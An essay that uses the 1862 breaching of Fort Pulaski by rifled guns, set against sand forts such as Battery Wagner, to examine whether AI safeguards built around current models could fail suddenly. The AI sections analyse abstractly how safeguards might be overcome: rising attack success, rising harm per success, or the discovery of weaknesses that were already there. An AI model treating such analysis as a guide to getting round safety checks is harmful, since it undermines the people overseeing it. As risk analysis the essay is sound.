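# Masonry Forts, Rifled Guns and AI Safeguards: Do Defences Built for Current Threats Fail Suddenly?

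## The forts, the guns and the argument about AI

Between 1816 and 1867 the United States built brick and stone forts to guard its harbours, in a programme now known as the Third System. Fort Pulaski in Georgia was one of the strongest. It surrendered in April 1862, a year into the American Civil War, after about thirty hours of fire in which a few rifled guns did most of the damage. Forts of heaped sand later withstood much heavier bombardment.

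The same kind of failure may be possible in artificial intelligence. AI developers design safeguards for what present models can do. If the next models are far more capable, the argument goes, those safeguards could give way all at once, as Fort Pulaski's walls did. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of the forts and the guns, and care with the phrase "fail suddenly", which can mean at least three things.

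### Brick, stone and earth

When British troops burned Washington during the War of 1812, the coast had only what the National Park Service's *Third System of Fortification* describes as a haphazard assortment of batteries and outposts. In 1816 Congress appropriated more than $800,000 for better defences, and President Madison appointed a board of officers to plan them. Its leading members were Simon Bernard, a French engineer who had been Napoleon's aide-de-camp, and Joseph Totten, later the US Army's chief engineer. The board proposed 50 sites in 1821 and nearly 150 more by 1850, according to the Coast Defense Study Group's *U.S. Seacoast Defense 1781-1948*. The Army built on about a quarter of them. The National Park Service's totals differ, with 42 new forts in *Third System of Coastal Forts* and only 34 completed forts in *The Third System of American Seacoast Defenses*, probably because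 the Army never finished some of the forts it began.

The board's case to Congress was largely about money. Americans distrusted standing armies, and their militia could not be expected to beat regular troops in the open field. Eldridge (1996) gives the board's estimates in *Brick Versus Earth*, a thesis on two Georgia forts. Without forts, a single six-month campaign to repel 20,000 invaders would take 77,000 troops and cost $23.1 million. The forts in the board's three priority classes would cost $16.54 million, last for decades and need about 7,200 men in peacetime.

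The expected enemy was a fleet, most likely a British one, and forts had large advantages over wooden ships. A ship's guns rolled with the sea, which made them harder to aim than guns on land. Eldridge gives the example of French ships that bombarded a Mexican castle in 1838 from about 2,000 yards and hit it with some 300 of 8,250 rounds. A ship had to come within 1,000 yards to break a masonry wall, and at that distance it suffered far more damage than the wall did.

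Engineers built forts in masonry even though they had known for centuries that earth absorbs solid shot better than brick or stone does. Earthworks, which are forts or batteries protected by banked earth or sand, were also cheap, and an earthen fort took only months to build. Eldridge describes how workers staked out the wall, put up a wooden box along the line, filled it with dirt, tamped the dirt down with logs and then removed the box. They made bombproofs, the covered shelters for men and powder, by packing earth over a frame of heavy timbers.

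But earth washes away, so earthworks needed constant upkeep. The country's two earlier rounds of coastal works, mostly earth with some masonry backing, had fallen apart once each war scare passed and interest lapsed. Earthworks were also easier for infantry to storm, looked "somehow unprofessional", in Eldridge's phrase, and held fewer guns. An earthen rampart carries one row of cannon along its top, with the crews exposed. A hollow masonry wall can hold two or three rows on a narrower base, in vaulted rooms called casemates that have an opening for each gun. Civil War Field Fortifications' *Sea Coast Fortifications* treats firepower as the main reason for the design, since the forts existed to stop fleets from running through narrow channels. Brick was also easy to get because every large city had brickworks.

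Fort Pulaski, on Cockspur Island at the mouth of the Savannah River, combined these choices. Labourers, many of them enslaved, drove 70-foot piles into the mud to support a fort planned to use 13 million bricks. The work took about eighteen years and cost over $1 million, compared with a first estimate of $333,000. The finished walls were 7.5 feet thick and 25 feet high.

The nearest firm ground for siege guns was on Tybee Island, about 1,700 yards from Pulaski. Quincy Gillmore, the Union engineer who later took the fort, quotes a standard work on breaching in *Series I Volume VI* of the war's official records. According to that work, guns could breach an exposed wall with certainty from 500 to 700 yards. (A breach is an opening large enough to expose the interior or admit attackers.) In extreme necessity, a commander might try it from as far as 1,000 yards, with a great deal of artillery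 and four to seven days of firing. Pulaski's engineers therefore relied on the water and the marsh and left its walls bare. At Fort Morgan in Alabama, which an army could approach by land, they had banked up earth in front of the masonry to shield it from distant guns.

They allowed for improvements in artillery. According to Eldridge, they assumed that if someone invented stronger guns with a longer range, the forts would have them too and could destroy an enemy's batteries while they were still being built. Totten had also considered facing the walls with iron. Barnard's *Notes on Sea-Coast Defence*, an Army engineer's 1861 defence of the system, quotes Totten's reasoning that plain masonry was much cheaper and would do until there were stronger grounds for thinking that "naval broadsides" could breach it. If such grounds emerged, the Army could bolt iron plates to the outside.

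### Smoothbore and rifled guns

A smoothbore cannon is a plain tube that fires a ball. A rifled gun has spiral grooves cut into the barrel, which make the projectile spin. A spinning projectile flies point first, so it can be long instead of round. A long projectile is heavier than a ball of the same width and meets less air resistance. It flies farther and more accurately, and it hits the target harder.

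The difference grows with distance. Early American rifled guns fired their projectiles at about the same speed as smoothbores, as the National Park Service's *Artillery Through the Ages* explains, but a round shot slowed so quickly that at 2,000 yards it struck at about a third of its initial speed. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the ball arrived with roughly a ninth of its initial energy. The rifled projectile lost speed very slowly. If it weighed twice as much as the ball and kept two-thirds of its initial speed (an invented figure, and perhaps a low one), it would have struck with eight times the ball's energy.

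Rifled guns had a much smaller advantage at short range. After the siege, Gillmore advised that heavy smoothbores were still useful for breaching within 700 yards, but that commanders should not use them for this beyond 1,000 yards.

An army could get rifled guns by converting its old ones. Inventors in Italy and Sweden had made working rifled cannon in 1846, and in 1860 the US Army scheduled half of its artillery for conversion. Its Ordnance Board took this to mean cutting grooves in the old barrels at the forts and arsenals where they already stood. An old 42-pounder converted under Charles James's patent fired an 84-pound shot. The converted guns could not withstand the extra pressure for long, but they did not need to last long in a siege.

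### The argument about AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting serious harm. Four kinds are common. In refusal training, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are separate systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Access limits restrict who may use a model, how heavily, and with which tools. In pre-release testing, developers and outside evaluators measure a model's dangerous abilities and try to get past its protections.

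The argument from the forts to these safeguards has four premises.

1. Masonry forts failed suddenly.
2. They did so because they were rigid and because their engineers had designed them around the older gun.
3. Developers likewise design AI safeguards around current models.
4. AI capabilities will step up.

Conclusion: the safeguards will fail suddenly.

The historical half of the argument is close to the usual account. Clary's *Fortification in the Civil War* describes Pulaski's "dramatically sudden obsolescence" and explains that engineers had built such forts to withstand solid shot from smoothbores. Premise 4 requires more than steady improvement. The rise must be large and fast enough to break something the safeguards depend on before anyone revises them, as the rifled gun broke the rule about 1,000 yards.

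The argument needs a further premise about how AI safeguards behave under stresses they were not designed for. Premise 2 attributes the forts' failure to two causes, their rigidity and a design fitted to the older gun, but premise 3 applies only the second to AI. The premises don't include the claim that AI safeguards are rigid. Someone could therefore accept all four and still deny the conclusion, because a safeguard fitted to today's models might weaken gradually rather than fail suddenly.

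### Three meanings of sudden failure

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Let *a* be the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a safeguard, and let *h* be the average harm from a successful attempt. The expected harm per attempt is then *a* × *h*. Let *b* be the developer's estimate of *a*, which may be wrong. The figures below are invented.

One possibility is that reliability drops quickly, so *a* rises sharply. For example, a safeguard might let through 1 attempt in 100 in the spring and 60 in 100 by the autumn, because attackers have better tools. Similarly, a fort's wall might withstand every gun on the far shore in one decade, but be breached by several of the guns there in the next.

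Or the harm from each failure, *h*, may rise quickly while reliability stays the same. Attackers might still succeed once in 100 tries, but what they get is far more dangerous because the model behind the safeguard has become much more capable. If *h* goes up fiftyfold, so does the expected harm, but a test that counts only how often the safeguard fails will show no change. Similarly, once Pulaski's wall was open, a shot that would earlier have chipped brick could have blown up the garrison. The National Park Service's *Battle for Fort Pulaski* recounts that projectiles flew through the gap and struck the walls of a magazine holding 40,000 pounds of powder.

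The last possibility is that people quickly discover a weakness that was already there. Suppose *a* was always 60 in 100, but the developer believed it was 1. When somebody runs the right test, *b* rises to 60. From outside this looks like a collapse, though the safeguard is no worse than it was the day before. The remedy is also different, because harder testing would have exposed this weakness earlier but can't find one that doesn't exist yet.

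Masonry had a weakness of this kind well before April 1862. In August 1860 British gunners tried rifled guns on a condemned brick tower at Eastbourne, on the Sussex coast. Its wall was seven and a half feet thick at ground level, the same as Pulaski's. From 1,032 yards, 158 hits opened a breach 24 feet wide. The gunners then fired smoothbores at a similar tower from almost the same distance, and General John Burgoyne, who reported on the trials, judged the result "altogether a failure". Gillmore knew of no other trial that had taken both kinds of gun as far as a breach, against the same masonry and at the same distance.

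The evidence existed, but it was thin, and able people read the situation differently. Totten said of Pulaski that "you might as well bombard the Rocky Mountains". In 1861 Barnard had set out to check whether the forts were still safe in an age of rapid invention. He mocked critics who thought stone walls were mere "crockery" against the new projectiles and, citing a British gunnery manual, wrote that rifled guns were not the most effective weapon against masonry. He may well have been right for the fight he had in mind. He expected that ships would have to come within 400 yards to harm a sound fort, and Burgoyne himself thought that rifled guns would have had little or no advantage at 500 or 600 yards, but the ones that breached Pulaski fired from about 1,650 yards.

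## How Fort Pulaski fell in thirty hours

Gillmore had nowhere nearer to put his guns. At the end of November 1861 General Thomas W. Sherman, who commanded the Union troops on that coast, sent him to Tybee Island to judge whether an army could take Pulaski from there. Gillmore reported on 1 December that it could, with equal numbers of rifled guns and mortars (short, wide cannon that lob shells over a wall). He expected five-eighths of the mortar shells to land inside the fort. In another letter to Sherman, *Captain Quincy Gillmore to Brigadier*, he named heavy rifled guns as his "chief reliance". But he thought success feasible only "on the supposition of exhaustless means", and he left open whether the attempt was worth the risk of failure.

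Sherman approved the plan but had doubts about the rifled guns "until their effect has been more fully tested". His endorsement, in *Series I Volume VI*, shows that he expected guns only to shake the walls at random. He doubted the rifled guns because a long projectile has to arrive point first, and the new ones would be useless at such a range if they tumbled in flight, as some did.

### Thirty-six guns on Tybee

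The first heavy gun reached Tybee on 21 February 1862. Schiller's *The Siege and Reduction of Fort Pulaski* reports that the troops landed 36 pieces over the next seven weeks. Sixteen were mortars, ten were columbiads (heavy smoothbores that fired balls of 68 or 128 pounds), and ten were rifled guns. Five of the rifled guns were 30-pounder Parrotts, and the other five were old smoothbores that the Army had grooved to fire James's projectiles. The men hauled everything across the marsh by hand, mostly at night because they were in view of the fort. Gillmore noted that 250 men could hardly move one of the 13-inch mortars.

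Only 14 of the 36 pieces were meant to breach the wall. These were the ten rifled guns and four of the columbiads, in three batteries between 1,650 and 1,740 yards from the fort. Gillmore ordered them to fire at the south-eastern corner. Shots that passed through a breach there could hit the back of the main powder magazine, which was in the diagonally opposite corner.

Fort Pulaski was poorly prepared to return fire. By Gillmore's count, it had 48 guns out of a full armament of 140, and 20 of them pointed at Tybee. According to Schiller, only seven could reach the Union's rifled guns. The fort's engineers had assumed its guns would be as good as the attacker's, but Colonel Charles Olmstead, its 25-year-old commander, had only one or two rifled guns (the sources disagree). When the firing began, he knew the exact position of only two of the eleven Union batteries.

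### 10 and 11 April

The first mortar fired at 8.15 on the morning of 10 April, and by 9.30 all the batteries were in action. Four of the columbiads soon recoiled off their mountings, though the crews got three of them back into service. The mortars, which had taken so much of the hauling, landed fewer than one shell in ten inside the fort. Before dark Gillmore had concluded that he would have to rely on the breach, and perhaps on an infantry assault through it.

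The breach was going better. By one o'clock Gillmore could see through a telescope that the rifled projectiles were going deep and that the chosen stretch of wall "was becoming rapidly honey-combed". But to most of the men on Tybee, according to the National Park Service, the fort looked nearly as solid that evening as it had in the morning, and they felt that the day's work had not brought surrender much closer.

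The damage was visible from inside the fort. Olmstead was standing in a casemate when a columbiad ball struck the outside of the wall, which was still unbroken, and "bulged the bricks on the inside". By the Park Service's figures, the guns had stripped two to four feet of brick from the corner by nightfall. *Fortification in the Civil War* instead gives two to four feet as the thickness remaining, out of seven and a half. Olmstead went out in the dark to look, and decades later he described the corner as "entirely breached". But he wrote to his wife at the time that another day would breach it entirely, and that letter is probably the better evidence.

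Gillmore kept four pieces firing slowly through the night to stop the garrison from repairing the breach or packing the casemates behind it with sandbags. The other guns resumed firing soon after sunrise. Within three hours they had laid one casemate completely open, and by eleven o'clock the next. About noon General Henry Benham, Gillmore's superior, saw the whole front of the first casemate, including the parapet, fall into the ditch, where the rubble formed a ramp. He ordered scaling ladders and began to plan an assault.

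At around one o'clock a shell flew through the breach, crossed the parade ground and burst in the entrance to the magazine. The magazine filled with light and smoke, but its twenty tons of powder did not explode. Olmstead judged that the next such shell might kill everyone in the fort, and at two o'clock he raised a white flag, although most of Pulaski's walls were still standing. The bombardment had killed one Union soldier and seriously wounded three Confederates.

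The thirty hours include a night when the breaching guns were almost silent, so they breached the wall in about eighteen hours of daylight. The standard manual had allowed four to seven days for guns firing from much closer range.

### How the wall came down

After the surrender, Gillmore had the holes in the wall near the breach measured and averaged three or more shots for each kind of gun. He thought the results were reliable. The table gives his penetration figures and the powder charges he had ordered.

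| Gun | Weight of shot (pounds) | Powder (pounds) | Distance (yards) | Penetration (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James rifle, old 42-pounder | 84 | 8 | 1,650 | 26 |
| James rifle, old 32-pounder | 64 | 6 | 1,650 | 20 |
| James rifle, old 24-pounder | 48 | 5 | 1,670 | 19 |
| Parrott rifle | 30 | 3.5 | 1,670 | 18 |
| 10-inch columbiad, smoothbore | 128 | 20 | 1,740 | 13 |
| 8-inch columbiad, smoothbore | 68 | 10 | 1,740 | 11 |

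The lightest rifled shot went deeper than a ball more than four times its weight, with about a sixth of the powder. But even the deepest hole reached less than a third of the way through Pulaski's 90-inch wall, so the gunners on Tybee had to break the wall apart with repeated hits.

Each type of projectile damaged the wall differently. Solid rifled shot bored in and cracked the brick around the hole. Rifled shells that burst on impact penetrated 20 to 25 per cent less deeply, by Gillmore's estimate, but blew out much wider craters. The big round balls penetrated poorly but were good at shaking loose the brick that the others had cracked, and after the siege Gillmore recommended using a few of them for that purpose. One Union soldier watched "a cart-load of brick" drop into the ditch with each hit.

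The new guns were far from perfect. The Park Service attributes most of the breach to just three James rifles. Many of the Parrott projectiles wobbled or turned end over end, as Sherman had feared, although Gillmore said only a tenth were defective. The bore of one 64-pounder James gun was also nearly a quarter of an inch too wide, and the gun "gave no good firing whatever".

The lower part of a brick wall holds up the rest, so a deep cut there endangers everything above the cut. According to a memorandum on attacking Fort Sumter, also in *Series I Volume VI*, cutting three feet into the masonry between the lower openings would make the wall above fall over "in a body", because the arches behind it push outwards. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Pulaski, where the wall flaked for a day and a half before the front of a casemate came down all at once.

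This is why Gillmore thought he could have widened the breach in either direction with "a comparatively trifling expenditure of metal". Troops could have got through about 30 feet of it, where two casemates stood fully open, but the guns had already shattered the wall for another 25 or 30 feet on each side. He put the width of battered-down wall at about 45 feet, and adding 25 to 30 feet at each end makes 95 to 105 feet. That fits the repairs, in which Union troops had to rebuild 100 feet of wall.

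### Metal per foot

To check whether the rifled gun was simply far more destructive, Gillmore compared Fort Pulaski with the Peninsular War of 1808 to 1814, when British armies breached several Spanish fortresses with smoothbores. Sir William Denison, a British engineer, had estimated from those sieges that a 100-foot breach in a rubble wall took 254,400 pounds of shot from 500 yards, or 2,544 pounds per foot.

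For Pulaski, Gillmore arrived at 110,643 pounds of metal fired at the breach, and divided it by a width of 45 feet:

110,643 ÷ 45 ≈ 2,458 pounds per foot.

The two results are within 4 per cent of each other, so pound for pound Gillmore's artillery did about as much damage as Wellington's had fifty years earlier. But Gillmore's guns did it from 1,700 yards, more than three times as far away, even though only 58 per cent of the metal they fired came from rifled guns. The longer range mattered because Pulaski relied on distance for its protection.

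Some of this arithmetic favours the new guns. The usable gap was 30 feet, but Gillmore counted 45 by including wall that his guns had knocked down in front of the casemate piers. He reasoned that this section would have been open without the piers behind it. Using 30 feet gives 3,688 pounds of metal per foot, 45 per cent more than in Spain. He also left out the shot aimed at the fort's own guns, which is fair. But he excluded a tenth of the Parrott projectiles and nearly half of the 64-pound James shot because they had flown badly. This leaves out the new guns' failures, and he made no similar allowance for the guns in Spain.

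On the other hand, Pulaski's wall was stronger, made of good brick backed by heavy piers and arches, while the Spanish walls were rubble backed by earth. A few more hours of firing would also have lowered the figure considerably, because the next stretch of wall was ready to fall. Gillmore called the comparison imperfect. It is good enough to rule out a tenfold rise in destructive power at Pulaski, but too rough to establish a difference of about a third in either direction.

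Rifled guns look more efficient in the Eastbourne trial of 1860, where they used 10,850 pounds of metal at a shorter range, or about 450 pounds per foot of breach. But that count excludes rounds that missed, and the target was an old tower with nobody firing back. Rifled guns probably did more damage per pound of metal as well as having a longer range, but it is hard to say how much of that gain remained in a real siege, with faulty ammunition and gunners who had trained for a week.

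### How sudden was it?

Two of the best engineers in the country had thought Pulaski safe. Schiller quotes a longer version of Totten's remark about the Rocky Mountains, which adds that a month's firing "with any number of guns of manageable caliber" could not reduce the fort. Schiller's sources are magazine articles from 1990 and 1991, so the wording may not be exact.

Robert E. Lee had worked on the fort as a young lieutenant and returned in November 1861 as the Confederate commander on that coast. He pointed to the nearest part of Tybee and told Olmstead to expect heavy shelling from there, but added that the enemy "cannot breach at that distance". The words come from Olmstead's recollections, published in 1917, which the National Park Service's *Robert E. Lee and Fort Pulaski* reproduces. Lee was following the textbooks, which by Olmstead's account put the limit at 800 to 900 yards. He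 was less confident by 23 February, when he wrote that the fort "may in time be reduced". But Union batteries had closed the river by then, and he may have meant that the garrison, which had received six months' food in January, would eventually run out.

Acting on this opinion, Lee told Olmstead to put heavy timbers and several feet of earth over the casemate doors, dig ditches in the parade ground to catch rolling shells, and build barriers between the guns on the ramparts. The garrison worked hard through the winter and had nearly finished when the bombardment started. These were sensible precautions against mortars, which turned out to be the weapon that mattered least. They may help explain why so few men were hurt, but they did nothing to protect the outer wall.

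Rifled guns had already been tested against masonry, so Olmstead was not quite right when he defended Lee by saying that their power against it was still "an unknown quantity". The British had published results from Eastbourne, and in September 1860 the Prussian army had tried rifled guns on obsolete fortifications at Jülich. Small guns there needed 126 rounds to open a 32-foot breach in a wall three feet thick, and larger ones needed 294 rounds to open a 46-foot breach in a wall twelve feet thick. Gillmore knew of such experiments, but in Schiller's judgement Lee apparently did not.

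But anyone who had read both reports would still have had to guess whether rifled guns on Tybee could breach the fort. The Prussians attacked the twelve-foot wall from 96 yards and never fired from more than 640, a range at which heavy smoothbores could also have made a breach. Only Eastbourne tested rifled guns beyond the smoothbores' limit, and the guns on Tybee were 60 per cent farther from their target than those at Eastbourne. Gillmore extrapolated and was right about the rifled guns, but he was just as willing to forecast what the mortars would do, and that forecast was wrong by a factor of at least six. Sherman's wish for more testing was reasonable, though it looks timid in hindsight, because there had been only one relevant trial.

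The speed of the collapse also had a precedent. Gillmore notes that at the second siege of Badajoz in Spain, fourteen smoothbores breached a castle wall in eight hours from 800 yards, though that wall was much weaker than Pulaski's. Bare masonry had always fallen quickly to heavy guns that were close enough. Pulaski's engineers had accepted this, and relied on the nearest firm ground being about 700 yards beyond breaching range.

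From what he had learned, Gillmore had little doubt that heavy rifled guns could breach the best brick wall from 2,300 to 2,500 yards. He wanted engineers to plan for at least three times the old safe distance of 900 to 1,000 yards. Pulaski had 700 yards to spare under the old rule but was at least 1,000 yards too close under the new one. Guns had been improving for years while the fort stayed the same. Because its protection depended so heavily on a single distance, the improvement made little visible difference until guns could breach the wall from across the water, and then it made nearly all the difference.

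The siege supports the claim that masonry forts failed suddenly if we count from the first shot, but the failure took twenty months if we count from the Eastbourne trials. The attack took eight weeks to prepare, although Gillmore thought a commander who knew to leave out the mortars and columbiads could have been ready in one. The one-week figure may be more worrying for a defender, because a second attack of this kind would come with far less warning than the first.

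### A fort built to fight ships

In April 1862 the House of Representatives asked whether the new guns called for changes to the forts. Totten's Engineer Department replied on 10 May, in a letter published in *The War of the Rebellion*, that the forts were "designed as defenses against hostile military power afloat". On the landward side, they had to hold off only a column of troops that came ashore to storm them from behind. If an enemy landed a siege train, the fort would fall "in due time" unless an army came to relieve it.

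No relief could reach Pulaski after the Union closed the river in February. Yet the department pointed out in *Series III Volume II* of the same records that the powerful Union squadron offshore "made no attempt to pass the fort" in its months there. The department accepted that guns now had longer range, better accuracy and more penetration, but argued that artillery had "no new quality added to it". Forts could also mount the larger guns, and could carry thicker iron than any ship.

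The department was defending its own work, and Gillmore rejected the first half of its argument. He wrote that what happened at Pulaski could not be dismissed with old maxims about forts falling to land attack. He had a point, because the maxim implied that a besieged fort would fall eventually but gave no reason to expect a breach from nearly a mile away on the second day. General David Hunter, who commanded the military department where the siege took place, went further and declared that no works of brick or stone could resist heavy rifled artillery.

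Gillmore did agree with the engineers about ships. In his report on the 1863 campaign against Charleston, in *Series I Volume XXVIII*, he recalled that military and naval men had not even discussed using the fleet's guns to reduce Pulaski. He added that Fort Sumter had driven off nine ironclads in forty minutes, though batteries on shore easily demolished it later. Masonry walls could therefore still hold off ships even when they were obsolete against guns on land.

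This complicates the second premise of the argument about AI, that masonry forts failed because their engineers had designed them around the older gun. That was part of the reason, but the engineers had also assumed that an enemy would come by water and find no useful ground within range on land, and that a fort under attack could be relieved. Better guns undid the assumption about range, but relief became impossible because the Confederates lost control of Tybee and the river, which had nothing to do with rifling. If a friendly army had held Tybee, Gillmore would have had nowhere to put his batteries.

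Fort Macon, a smaller masonry fort that guarded the harbour at Beaufort, North Carolina, is a second case. On 25 April 1862, two weeks after Pulaski surrendered, Union troops opened fire on it from behind the sand dunes with eight mortars and three Parrott rifles. Four gunboats joined in, but the fort's guns drove them off in little more than an hour. The Parrotts, about 1,500 yards away, kept firing. By late afternoon they had cracked the walls badly enough to threaten a powder magazine, and the garrison surrendered the next morning.

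## Why sand forts held, and how they were taken

In the summer of 1863 Gillmore bombarded Battery Wagner, a fort made of beach sand on Morris Island, at the mouth of Charleston Harbor. His rifled guns were heavier than those he had used at Pulaski, but they could not breach it. He eventually took the fort by digging trenches toward it and threatening an infantry assault.

### What sand does to a shell

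Sand slows a projectile quickly because its hard, sharp grains rub against one another as the projectile pushes through them. *Sedimentary Geology and the Effectiveness of Confederate Temporary Coastal Fortifications* (Hippensteel, 2017) adds that shells sank far enough into fine or medium sand for it to smother the explosion and slow the fragments. Unlike brick, stone and timber, sand also doesn't throw out splinters when a shell hits it.

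Sand did not stop bullets especially well, though. In a table of tests in *Series I Volume XXVIII* of the official records, rifle bullets fired from 10 to 15 yards went about three inches into dry yellow pine, six or seven inches into bags of dry sand, and as much as 14 inches into loose damp sand. These results don't support the geologist Hippensteel, who told HistoryNet that sand did best "in every case" when Gillmore had small arms fired at various siege materials. Sand's advantages were that a builder on a beach could pile it as thickly as he liked, and that most of it was still there after a hit.

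Gillmore explains why in his 1865 book, *Engineer and Artillery Operations Against the Defences of Charleston Harbor in 1863*. Wagner's banks lay at roughly the slope at which sand naturally settles, and a rifled projectile striking such a slope almost always glanced off. It dug a small hollow and threw the sand a short way, and much of that sand fell back into the area under fire, where the next shot had to move it again. Gillmore thought that at least nine-tenths of the bank's resistance came from sand that earlier shots had displaced several times. At Pulaski, the broken brick fell into the ditch and no longer protected anything.

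A sand bank also has no upper storey, so a hole in it doesn't bring down anything above. Men with shovels can fill the hole after dark.

All this applies to clean quartz sand. Gillmore insisted on a "capital distinction" between it and ordinary earth, which shot penetrates much more easily. Sand wet from rain also resisted shot less well than dry sand. According to Hippensteel, adding clay helps a bank withstand wind and water but makes it weaker against shells and harder to repair.

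### Fort McAllister

Fort McAllister guarded the Ogeechee River, the southern way into Savannah. It was a sand fort with seven guns when the Union navy used it as a practice target for its new ironclads in early 1863. On 27 January five ships, one of them carrying a 15-inch gun, fired at it for four hours. Eldridge notes that nobody had used a gun that size against an earthen fort before. The gun did no lasting damage. On 1 February the ships tried smaller, faster-firing guns, which tore up the parapets and knocked one of the fort's guns off its mounting. The garrison repaired most of the damage overnight.

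In the longest test, on 3 March, three ironclads bombarded the fort for eight hours according to Gillmore, seven according to the Confederate engineers, and six according to HistoryCentral's *Civil War Naval History March 1863*. Captain Percival Drayton, who commanded the ships, reported that they had cut immense holes in the earth, but "no injury was done which a good night's work would not repair". He doubted that ironclads could ever make the fort untenable, even with as many as the channel could hold.

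The defenders' records agree with him. McCrady, Georgia's chief engineer, recorded that one shell had displaced about a cubic yard of earth on the outer slope. Seven shots had struck the bombproof without damaging it. A few days later, Harris found the battery "in good condition in every respect" and remarked that ironclads were not such formidable monsters after all (*Report of Major D. B. Harris*).

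The navy had understood that the repairs were the problem. According to Eldridge, who dates the attack two days earlier, mortar boats fired occasionally through the night to stop them. The fort's commander would normally have made enslaved labourers do the work, but he used soldiers instead. By morning they had repaired much of the damage, and the ships withdrew.

McAllister is limited evidence about rifled guns, because most of the ironclads' guns were very large smoothbores. Monitors also fired very slowly. When nine ironclads attacked Fort Sumter a month later, they fired 154 rounds in total.

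### Battery Wagner in July

Wagner ran across Morris Island at a narrow point, with the Atlantic on one side and a marsh on the other, so attackers could approach only along the beach. Gillmore landed on the south of the island on 10 July 1863 and attacked the fort the next morning with little preparation. Some of his men got onto the parapet, but the attack failed and he lost nearly 400 men.

Gillmore then prepared properly. On 18 July the army's batteries and the fleet fired almost 10,000 heavy rounds into the fort, most of them between midday and dusk. The garrison sheltered in the bombproof. The fort's guns facing the land batteries soon stopped firing back, and those facing the sea nearly did, which Gillmore took to mean that the bombardment had worked. According to Civil War Monitor's *The Education of Quincy Gillmore*, also by Hippensteel, nine-tenths of the fort's artillery was intact,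 though much of it was covered in sand, and the gunners were saving ammunition for the assault they expected. The bombardment had killed eight men, roughly one for every 1,200 rounds.

At dusk 5,000 or 6,000 Union infantry advanced up the beach, led by the 54th Massachusetts, one of the first Black regiments raised in the North. The neck of sand narrowed as they approached, crowding them together. Two regiments got in at the seaward end, where the North Carolina troops assigned to defend it had left their posts, but they could not organise themselves in the dark. Hippensteel gives the losses as 1,515 Union soldiers and 222 Confederates. The 54th alone lost 256 of about 600 men, according to the National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Effects of Canister Shot in the Civil War*.

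The sand protected the defenders and also misled the attackers. At Pulaski, Gillmore could watch through a telescope as the wall came apart. But a churned-up sand bank looks much the same whether or not the people under it can still fight, so he relied on the fort's silence and wrongly concluded that they could not.

### The siege and the last bombardment

Gillmore's men then dug zigzag trenches up the island, under fire from Wagner and from batteries across the marsh. By 26 August they were 240 yards from the fort, and by the next morning about 100. The last stretch was a ridge of sand some 25 yards wide and no more than two feet deep, which the sea washed over in rough weather. The Confederates had laid land mines in the ground beyond it. Digging by day became impossible, and a bright moon made it nearly as dangerous by night. Gillmore recalled that "matters indeed seemed at a stand-still".

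He restarted the advance on 5 September with a 42-hour bombardment. Seventeen mortars shelled the fort to keep the garrison under cover and away from its guns, while thirteen heavy rifled guns fired at one corner of the bombproof to break it open. By day the *New Ironsides*, a large armoured warship, skipped 11-inch shells off the water, up the slope and into the fort. At night, calcium lights lit the fort and dazzled anyone looking out.

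Within hours the mortars had almost silenced the fort, and the diggers became so safe that men off duty climbed out of the trenches to look around. On the night of 6 September the diggers passed the fort's south face and reached the edge of its ditch. Gillmore ordered an assault for nine the next morning, but the garrison escaped by boat around midnight, and he captured only seventy men.

The rifled guns did much less. They fired 1,411 projectiles, of which 1,173, weighing 122,230 pounds, struck the bombproof. Gillmore examined the bombproof afterwards and estimated that these hits had removed 165 cubic yards of sand. The shelter, which could hold at least 1,500 men, was "practically intact".

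According to Hippensteel's article, however, the bombproof magazine had begun to show through the sand, and this helped persuade the commander to leave. The two accounts are not far apart, since Gillmore wrote that the projectiles "were slowly eating their way into it" and that the attempt failed "for want of time". He evidently thought the guns would have got through eventually, but the trenches reached the ditch first.

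### How much better was sand than brick?

Dividing the metal by the sand gives

122,230 ÷ 165 ≈ 741 pounds of metal per cubic yard.

At Gillmore's assumed weight of 90 pounds per cubic foot, each pound of metal that hit removed about 3.3 pounds of sand.

He set this beside the 110,643 pounds that had breached Pulaski, but did not work out a volume for the brick. A rough one is possible. Pulaski's wall was 7.5 feet thick and 25 feet high, and Gillmore counted 45 feet of it as open. If the guns removed the wall at its full height and thickness, they brought down

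45 × 25 × 7.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 312 cubic yards,

at a cost of about 354 pounds of metal per cubic yard. That ignores the piers and arches behind the wall, which would make the true volume larger, and any brick left standing at the bottom, which would make it smaller. The table also shows the result for the 30-foot gap that troops could have used, and for all the metal fired at Wagner, including the shots that missed.

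| Fort and basis of the estimate | Metal (pounds) | Material removed (cubic yards) | Pounds per cubic yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulaski, 45 feet of wall | 110,643 | 312 | 354 |
| Pulaski, 30 feet of wall | 110,643 | 208 | 531 |
| Wagner, metal that hit the bombproof | 122,230 | 165 | 741 |
| Wagner, all metal fired | 150,505 | 165 | 912 |

On these figures, removing a cubic yard of sand took between 1.4 and 2.6 times as much metal as removing a cubic yard of brick. Sand's real advantage was probably greater, because every breaching gun at Wagner was rifled, none was smaller than a 100-pounder, and some were only 820 yards away. Even so, the ratio is modest given how differently the two sieges turned out.

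The main difference was in how the loss affected each fort. Removing 312 cubic yards from Pulaski's wall exposed the magazine and forced a surrender, while removing 165 cubic yards from Wagner's bombproof only made it somewhat thinner. Wagner's 1,500 men could easily have replaced that sand by moving about three cubic feet each, but they would have had to go outside, which the mortars and lights made nearly suicidal. McAllister's garrison could repair its fort at night because the navy managed only scattered fire after dark.

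Gillmore warned against comparing the two sieges hastily. Pulaski's wall stood upright while Wagner's cover sloped gently, so shape as well as material favoured Wagner. He thought brick heaped up in the same shape would still have done worse, because each hit would have knocked large pieces away. In his official report, in *Series I Volume XXVIII*, he asked whether all batteries should be made of something like sand, "in which repairs are easily made", or covered in iron.

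### Fort Sumter, brick and then rubble

Fort Sumter was almost a test of how well a heap of brick would hold. Its brick walls were five feet thick and rose nearly 50 feet above low water. The fort covered almost all of the artificial island it stood on in the harbour, which left no room for a protective slope of sand outside. Barnes (1952), in *Fort Sumter*, reports that the Confederates instead filled the rooms behind the wall facing Morris Island with sand and damp cotton bales. Two deserters told Gillmore that this packing was 18 or 20 feet thick. The Confederates also expected to lose the fort's firepower eventually, and by mid-August 1863 they had cut its armament from 68 guns and mortars to 40, sending many of the best to other batteries.

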